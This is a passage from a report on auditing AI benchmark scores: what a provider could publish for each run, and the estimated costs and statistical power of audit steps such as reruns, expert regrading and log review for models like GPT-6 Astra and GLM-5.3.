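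| Endpoint, returned model name, effort, output limit, harness version | A wrong model or setting | General rules, but no full record for each score |
| Failed, blank and cut-off replies for each test | Lost answers | Retry rule only |
| Share of attempts that reached the grader | Ungraded work counted as failure | Not in the feed |
| Result for each question, under a code | Shared mistakes and the precision of a tie | Not in the feed |
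| Margin of error and the runs behind it | Differences that may be chance | General estimate only |
| Frozen ratings used in the total | Arithmetic errors | Not in the feed |
| Funding, free credits and early access | Conflicts of interest | Not in the feed |

For each question, the provider needs to publish only a code such as "Q417" and whether the model got it right. The codes should stay the same for every model so that outsiders can compare two models question by question. The provider should leave out the exact time of each answer, because a developer could use it to match the codes with requests in its own records.

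Storage isn't a serious obstacle. GLM-5.3 wrote 135 million tokens during its run of the index, which is roughly half a gigabyte of text at four characters per token. The files and command outputs the model read would take up more space, but many are the same for every model.

### What an audit would cost

An auditor should check a random sample of scores and any that readers have disputed. The costs below are for a run like Astra's at launch, which cost $3,013.30 according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. The working times and the expert's fee are assumptions.

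| Step | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Recalculate the total from the benchmark scores | An hour's work |
| Check settings, token counts, failures and the share of attempts graded | A day's work |
| Compare results for each question with those of the previous model | A day's work |
| Have a language model search the logs, then check what it flags | $84 for Astra's own output, plus the cost of reading tool results, and a day's work |
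| Have an expert regrade 100 answers | $2,500, for 15 minutes each at $100 an hour |
| Rerun a random tenth of the tasks | $300 |
| Rerun the whole index | $3,013 |
| Run the whole index ten times to measure its noise | $30,000 |

The $84 is the cost of having a model read Astra's 42 million output tokens once, at $2 per million input tokens, the median for models in Astra's price range.

The first three steps need no new model runs and could have caught the ungraded attempts that Liu found. The partial rerun is cheap but can detect only large faults. If a full run has a margin of ±1 point, a rerun of a tenth of the tasks would have to differ from the original by about 4.5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The partial rerun could therefore reveal that someone had tested Astra at low effort on version 5, but not a two-point error. A full rerun could detect a difference of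 about 1.4 points.

Regular audits don't have to cover every model. If one score in ten is seriously wrong, an auditor who reruns ten randomly chosen models has a 65% chance of including at least one faulty score. With twenty models, the chance is 88%. At Astra's price, twenty full reruns would cost about $60,000.

Newer versions of the index may be more expensive to check. GLM-5.3 costs about a seventh as much as Astra for input and less than a tenth as much for output, but running it on version 5 still cost $3,496, including $2,901 for input.

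A government that uses an index to allocate public support could pay for an audit itself. A complete rerun of all four models in South Korea's second round would have cost about $12,000, even at Astra's price.
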